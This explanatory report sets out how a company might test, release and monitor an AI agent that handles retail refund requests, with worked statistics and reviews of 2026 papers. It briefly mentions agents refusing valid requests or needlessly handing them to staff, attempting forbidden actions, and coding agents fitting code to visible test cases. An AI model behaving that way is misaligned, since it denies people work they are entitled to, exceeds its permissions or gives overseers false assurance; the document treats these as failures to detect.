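Before it has any usage figures, a company can find out whether an agent copes with unusual requests. Suppose a software company is building an AI agent that handles refund requests for online retailers. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order and the retailer's returns policy, and pays the refund, refuses it or passes the request to staff. The company has developed the agent with 30 retailers and hopes to sell it to hundreds more. All figures about this company are invented.

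### Setting limits and defining failure

The company first writes down the agent's operating envelope. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) divides such a description into four parts: how much the agent does without approval, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it.

The refund agent works without approval on written requests in English, for physical goods costing up to $200. It may read orders, reply to customers and refund the card used for the purchase. It may not refund a different card, change an address or handle a dispute that a bank has opened. Payment software that the agent can't alter blocks refunds to other cards and stops all payments once a retailer's refunds reach a daily limit. If the envelope covered only "routine refunds", the company could dismiss any failure as not routine.

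The company also has to define failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends counting unacceptable methods as well as wrong results, so a correct refund is a failure if the agent skipped the identity check. The survey treats handing an uncertain case to a person as reliable behaviour. Under that rule alone, an agent that passed every request to staff would score 100%, so the company counts a handover as a success only when the request lies outside the envelope or lacks information the agent needs.

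### Holding out whole retailers

Next, the company lists what can vary: the customer's wording, the product, the returns policy, the order system, the season and the state of the agent's tools. Several of these change together when the agent moves to a new retailer, so new requests from the original 30 retailers would be too easy a test.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the same advice about texts by different people. If a program will classify texts by new people, no person's texts should be in both the training and test data. But if it will only be used on people already in the data, it is useful for the program to learn their habits. Likewise, a company that planned to serve only its original 30 retailers could test the agent on their new requests.

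This company recruits 30 more retailers for the test and draws 50 past requests at random from each. Ideally it would choose the retailers at random too, since volunteers may have tidier records than later customers. The retailers used in development should also be varied, just as household robots benefited from training in many homes. Developers who have worked only with clothes shops may not notice that their agent treats every product as having a size.

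Experienced staff work out the correct decision for each request, and a second person checks a sample. Mistakes in these answers can make an agent look overconfident when it was right. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that removing airline tasks with known grading errors raised agents' predictability scores almost universally.

### Altered requests and repeated runs

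The developers then change each request in ways that shouldn't affect the decision. They reword it without changing the facts and reformat the order data, for example by writing dates with the month first. They also make tools fail. The most revealing fault may be a payment service that pays the refund but fails to confirm it, because an agent that tries again will pay twice.

Some changes should affect the decision. If a retailer allows returns for 30 days, the developers can move a purchase from 29 days ago to 31, or keep the date and change the policy to 14 days. An agent that goes by what retailers usually do, instead of reading the policy, will get some of these cases wrong, and rewording alone would not expose the problem.

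The company also runs every request five times to check whether the agent makes the same decision each time, although these runs can't replace requests from new retailers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the model's temperature just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour under test. The company should test with the settings its customers will get.

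### Pass marks and the cost of failures

A correct result saves $5 of staff time. The company estimates from retailers' records of past mistakes that a failure costs $45 on average. By the break-even formula, the agent must succeed on more than 45/50, or 90%, of requests. Before running any tests, the company sets these pass marks.

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Success at new retailers | Lower end of the 95% interval above 90% |
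| Success on reworded requests | At most 2 points lower than with the original wording |
| Five repeated runs | Same decision every time on at least 90% of requests |
| Attempts at a forbidden action | None, even if the software blocks them |

Hsu and colleagues also want minimum results set before testing, and would let one failed safety requirement block approval however good the average is. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service agent should reach minimum levels of consistency and predictability before it leaves a pilot. Neither paper gives general figures for these minimums, which depend on the work.

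In its first run, the agent handles 1,395 of the 1,500 requests correctly, or 93%. The 105 failures differ greatly in cost.

| Failure | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused a valid request or needlessly passed it to staff | 70 | $15 | $1,050 |
| Paid too much or paid a refund that wasn't due | 33 | $75 | $2,475 |
| Paid correctly but didn't report a dangerous product | 2 | $600 | $1,200 |

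The average failure costs $45, as the company estimated, and the agent gains $1.50 a request. But the two unreported dangers account for a quarter of the cost of failures. If three wrongly refused requests had been unreported dangers instead, the average failure would have cost $62 and the break-even rate would have been 92.5%.

Testing is a poor way to control failures this rare. Even if the system handled 1,500 independent requests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as one in 500 by the 3/n rule. A handwritten rule that sends staff every message mentioning fire, electric shock or injury would probably do more good, and cost less, than thousands of extra tests.

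### Why 1,500 requests count as 254

Requests from the same retailer share a policy, an order system and a type of product, so the agent tends to do well or badly on many of them together. The within-site correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between sites, here retailers. With m requests from each retailer, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

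Dividing the number of requests by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent requests. If ρ is 0.1 and each of 30 retailers supplies 50 requests, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 1,500 requests carry as much information as about 254 independent ones.

At an average success rate of 93%, even a correlation of 0.1 means that retailers' true success rates have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points.

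The Wilson interval for a success rate p measured on n independent requests is

(np + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z × √(np(1 − p) + z²/4) / (n + z²)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Putting in 1,500 requests gives an interval of 91.6 to 94.2%, and the agent appears to pass. Anglin recommends replacing n with the effective number, 254, and reducing it again, here to 233, because 30 retailers give only a rough idea of how much retailers differ. The interval becomes 89.0 to 95.6%, so the company has not shown that the agent breaks even.

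Anglin tested such corrections in simulations with an average accuracy of 90% and a correlation of about 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts from each, an interval closely related to the Wilson interval contained the true value 93.0% of the time after the first correction and 94.7% after both. Another common method calculates clustered errors directly from the data, but it tends to underestimate them when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for this method.

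Published correlations vary widely. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) measured 0.077 among repeated runs on the same fact. Correcting for this widened one of its intervals enough that the effect could no longer be distinguished from zero. *Who Gets Named* (2026) measured 0.258 among answers to the same prompt, so 2,400 answers carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. None of these figures comes from an agent working for different companies, so the refund company has to estimate its own correlation. If ρ were 0.03, the interval would be 90.6% to 94.8% and the agent would pass.

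The company can narrow the interval by adding retailers, but adding requests from the same retailers hardly helps. The costs below assume $500 to connect a retailer, $4 for a person to work out the right decision and 20 cents to run the agent once.

| Retailers | Requests from each | Equivalent independent requests | 95% interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 254 | 89.0–95.6% | $21,300 |
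| 30 | 500 | 295 | 89.3–95.5% | $78,000 |
| 60 | 25 | 441 | 90.2–95.1% | $36,300 |
| 150 | 10 | 789 | 91.0–94.6% | $81,300 |

However many requests the company takes from 30 retailers, they can't give a more precise estimate than 300 independent requests would (30/0.1). With 50 requests from each retailer, the company would need about 77 retailers to narrow the interval to 2 points either side, and about 300 to narrow it to 1 point.

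Ten requests from each of 150 retailers give the most information per request, but not per dollar. If a retailer costs C to connect and a request costs c to test, the most economical number of requests per retailer is

√((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

which is about 33 here. The original 50 was a reasonable choice.

The company should fix the number of retailers in advance or set a stricter pass mark for a second look at the results. If it keeps adding retailers until the agent passes, each new look gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck. If the developers use the failures to improve the agent, those 30 retailers are no longer held out, and the next test needs new ones.

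Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar benefit from variety when they analysed 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. They measured how reliably a test ranks models, using a score from 0 to 1. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the score by at most 0.097, because too few harnesses had been tested. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected score from 0.44 to 0.75. The projected cost of a reliable ranking fell by up to 83%. The refund company needs a success rate rather than a ranking, but variety helps for much the same reason.

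An average of 93% is also a poor guide to how the agent will perform for any particular retailer. If success rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for proportions, about a quarter of retailers would be below the 90% break-even rate. The agent could make money overall while losing it for one retailer in four, so each new retailer needs its own short trial.

### Measuring adaptability

Where the agent's success rate at a retailer is below 90%, it may need only a little local preparation. To measure how much, the company gives the agent some solved requests from each held-out retailer and tests it on other requests from the same retailer. Plotting success against the number of examples gives an adaptation curve. Two agents might produce these results, averaged over the 30 retailers.

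| Solved local examples | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 72% |
| 10 | 91% | 80% |
| 30 | 93% | 88% |
| 100 | 94% | 96% |

Agent A is more adaptable, because it breaks even with ten examples or fewer, while agent B needs more than 30. But B eventually gains $3 a request, compared with $2 for A. A large retailer with plenty of past requests should choose B. A small retailer that gets ten requests a month should choose A, because it would take ten months to collect 100 examples. A benchmark that reported only the final scores would rank B higher, even for the small retailer.

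Averaging over retailers matters here too, because a success rate of 90% measured on 100 requests at a single retailer is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. That is enough to hide the difference between the agents at several points on the curve.

Hours of set-up are another useful measure. Suppose set-up costs $100 an hour, the company gains $1.50 per request, and the first retailer took 200 hours. If the tenth takes 20 hours, the company recovers the $2,000 after about 1,300 requests, which takes about three months for a retailer with 5,000 requests a year. If the tenth takes 180 hours, the company needs 12,000 requests, which takes the same retailer more than two years.

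A low setup cost at the tenth site doesn't prove that the agent is adaptable, because the engineers may have become faster or the tenth retailer may use the same order system as the first. The company should record which rules its engineers wrote for each retailer, then rerun the test without them. If the success rate falls from 93% to 75%, the agent depends heavily on special-casing, and the engineers will probably have to do similar work at the eleventh site.

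*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) makes learning and adaptation one of five dimensions for evaluating agents. For a buyer, the most useful measure of this dimension is how much local experience the system needs to reach a profitable success rate.

### Shadow running

An agent that passes these tests has still handled only past requests. In a shadow run, it receives live requests and records what it would do, while staff continue to serve the customers.

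*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested shadow running on upgrades to agents that control physical machines. It revealed an average of 17 policy-related changes in behaviour and 8 cases of unstable retrying per repetition that tests in an isolated environment had missed. The isolated tests caught all the cases in which an upgrade made recovery from errors worse, so they were still needed.

Hospitals have used the method too. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which a model predicted how long patients would stay across 1,052 admissions. Clinicians could not see the predictions, so these could not influence treatment. Hospitals have no standard way of running such silent trials, and the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found wide differences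 in how researchers ran and reported them.

A shadow run of the refund agent would reveal new kinds of request and faults in live systems. It wouldn't show how customers respond to the agent, because they never see its replies. Staff make mistakes too, so somebody has to judge who was right each time they and the agent disagree. Even then, the company will miss cases where both made the same mistake.

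### Staged release and rollback

The company then lets the agent act on a small share of requests. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5 to 10% of traffic to a new version for 24 to 48 hours and reverting if results get worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds that the company should set the rules for stopping in advance.

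Two days is enough to catch a version that crashes, but not one that is slightly worse. If the company handles 2,000 requests a day, 5% of the requests over two days is 200. A version that fails 7% of the time would average 14 failures in 200 requests, and one that fails 10% of the time would average 20, a difference that could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the company would have to check about 630 requests, which would take more than six days.

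Staff need to check a random sample of results, including ones that nobody has questioned, because complaints won't reveal every error. Customers complain when the agent refuses a valid refund, but few will report that it paid them too much.

The old and new versions should run at the same time, with each retailer's requests split randomly between them. Comparing the new version in January with the old one in November would confuse the effect of the software with the rise in returns of unwanted Christmas presents. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that staged release comes from ordinary software and that its use for models facing such shifts has received little formal study.

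Rolling back the system can't recover money already paid, so the daily refund limit matters. The company could also start with refunds below $50 and raise the maximum as it gathers evidence.

### Monitoring and retesting

Suppose staff check 200 random requests a week and investigate if they find 23 or more failures. When the true failure rate is 7%, this raises a false alarm about once in 70 weeks. If the rate doubles to 14%, the check has about an 87% chance of detecting the increase in the first week. If it rises only to 10%, the chance is about 27% a week, so the increase will typically go unnoticed for several weeks. The company can get earlier hints from changes in the kinds of product, the average refund or the share of requests the agent hands over.

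A test programme should measure failures against the amount of work done. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* examines 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when driverless test cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo had the most, with 224, but Zoox, with 58, had seven times Waymo's rate per mile. The survey also found that Waymo's apparent improvement over the period could have been due to chance, once the analysis allowed for the way such events bunch together. For the refund agent, 40 failures in 4,000 requests at one retailer are less worrying than 10 in 200 at another.

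The system needs a new test after any change to its model, instructions or tools, and after a harness update like the one that affected GPT-5.1. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* found that adding to a model's instructions could improve one measure and worsen another. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) therefore includes a comparison with the previous version before release.

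Miller recommends comparing versions question by question. Suppose a new model gets 1,410 of the same 1,500 requests right, up from 1,395. It fixes 60 failures and introduces 45 new ones. Even before correcting for clustering, the interval for the 1-point improvement runs from −0.3 to 2.3 points, so the improvement could be luck. The 45 new failures deserve more attention than the overall score. If 30 of them are at one retailer and none of the fixes are, the agent now fails 30 more of that retailer's 50 requests, and the retailer should stay on the old version.

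The company also has to renew the test, or developers will gradually fit the agent to it, as coding agents fitted their code to visible test cases. It could replace ten of its test retailers every quarter and let the developers study the ones it removes.

### Proposals from 2026

Banks particularly need such evidence because, in April 2026, US banking regulators excluded generative AI and agents from their guidance on managing model risk. Hsu, who once headed the regulator of US national banks, and colleagues propose a standard reliability profile for each deployed agent. It would state the envelope, the test results, how long the results remain valid and which changes would invalidate them. In their two worked examples, a profile is valid for at most a month.

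The profiles have three levels of evidence. At the lowest, a bank compiles its own documents and settings without running the agent. At the middle level, the bank tests the agent itself, and at the highest, an independent assessor tests it. Each of the four parts of the envelope gets its own level, and the whole profile gets the lowest of the four, so strong evidence about one part can't make up for weak evidence about another.

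The most original part of the proposal concerns human approval. A bank may describe an agent as supervised because a person approves every action, but if reviewers approve everything within seconds, according to the records, the agent has to be classed as more autonomous in its profile. A bank can test its reviewers by adding harmless but incorrect actions to those awaiting approval and counting how many they catch. The refund company would need this test if it relied on staff to approve large refunds.

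The paper is a working draft and reports no results from real deployments. It lists as open questions how often to repeat tests and which measures best predict real incidents.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting more general, voluntary guidance. Its draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was open for comment until the end of March. It treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Researchers at Princeton University replied that repeated runs, altered tasks, and reports of the worst outcomes as well as the average should be basic requirements. They also want evaluators to publish full records of runs, because an agent can break a rule and still reach a correct result.

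In another NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe statistical models that separate the sources of variation in test results. NIST's August draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations that build their own tests (ANSI, 2026). The agency has also started a voluntary programme that scores AI models on hidden data (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). The programme will begin with few tasks, so it can't replace a company's own tests.

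### Releasing changes on automated checks alone

Some companies let software that passes automated tests go live without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 32% already allowed this for some low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were building towards it. The combined share fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

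The survey had only 140 respondents, all VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the July survey used a different group. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 53% of the August group, against 44% in July. The figure also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so the change in their share doesn't explain the overall fall. But a large one-month swing between self-selected groups is weak evidence about companies in general. Fortune (2025) reports that in a larger survey from July 2025, sponsored by two companies that sell automation and cloud services, 43% of 603 business leaders trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks.

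In the VentureBeat survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then failed customers in the past year. A company with one bad release in a hundred counts the same as one with fifty, so the figure doesn't measure how often releases fail. It does suggest that a system that passes internal tests should still be released in stages.

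### Evidence and cost

The steps differ in how much evidence supports them. The costs below are for the refund company, using the same prices as before.

| Step | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test at 30 new retailers | Strong: statistical theory, simulations and failures at new sites | $21,300 |
| Four more runs and three altered versions of each request | Good: benchmark studies reveal differences that single runs miss | $2,100 |
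| Shadow run of 2,000 requests, with 200 disagreements to judge | Limited: one experiment on upgrades and some hospital trials | $1,200 |
| Staged release with 630 checked requests | Mostly engineers' experience | $2,500 |
| Weekly check of 200 requests | Sound statistics, but little evidence on field results | $41,600 a year |
| Full retest after a model change | Good: updates can change results sharply | $2,400 |

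*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites an interview study in which engineers used staged release and quick rollback to make up for the limits of earlier tests. The study shows that practitioners value these steps, but not how many failures they prevent. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends controls on agents' information, memory and actions as good practice, but notes that nobody has yet measured their effect in deployment.

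Monitoring costs much more than retesting because people have to judge new decisions, whereas the company already knows the right decisions for the retests. At 2,000 requests a day and $1.50 a request, the company gains about $1.1 million a year from the agent, so it can easily afford the whole programme. A single retailer with 5,000 requests a year gains only $7,500. It can afford a short local trial but has to get most of its evidence from tests that its supplier ran at other retailers.
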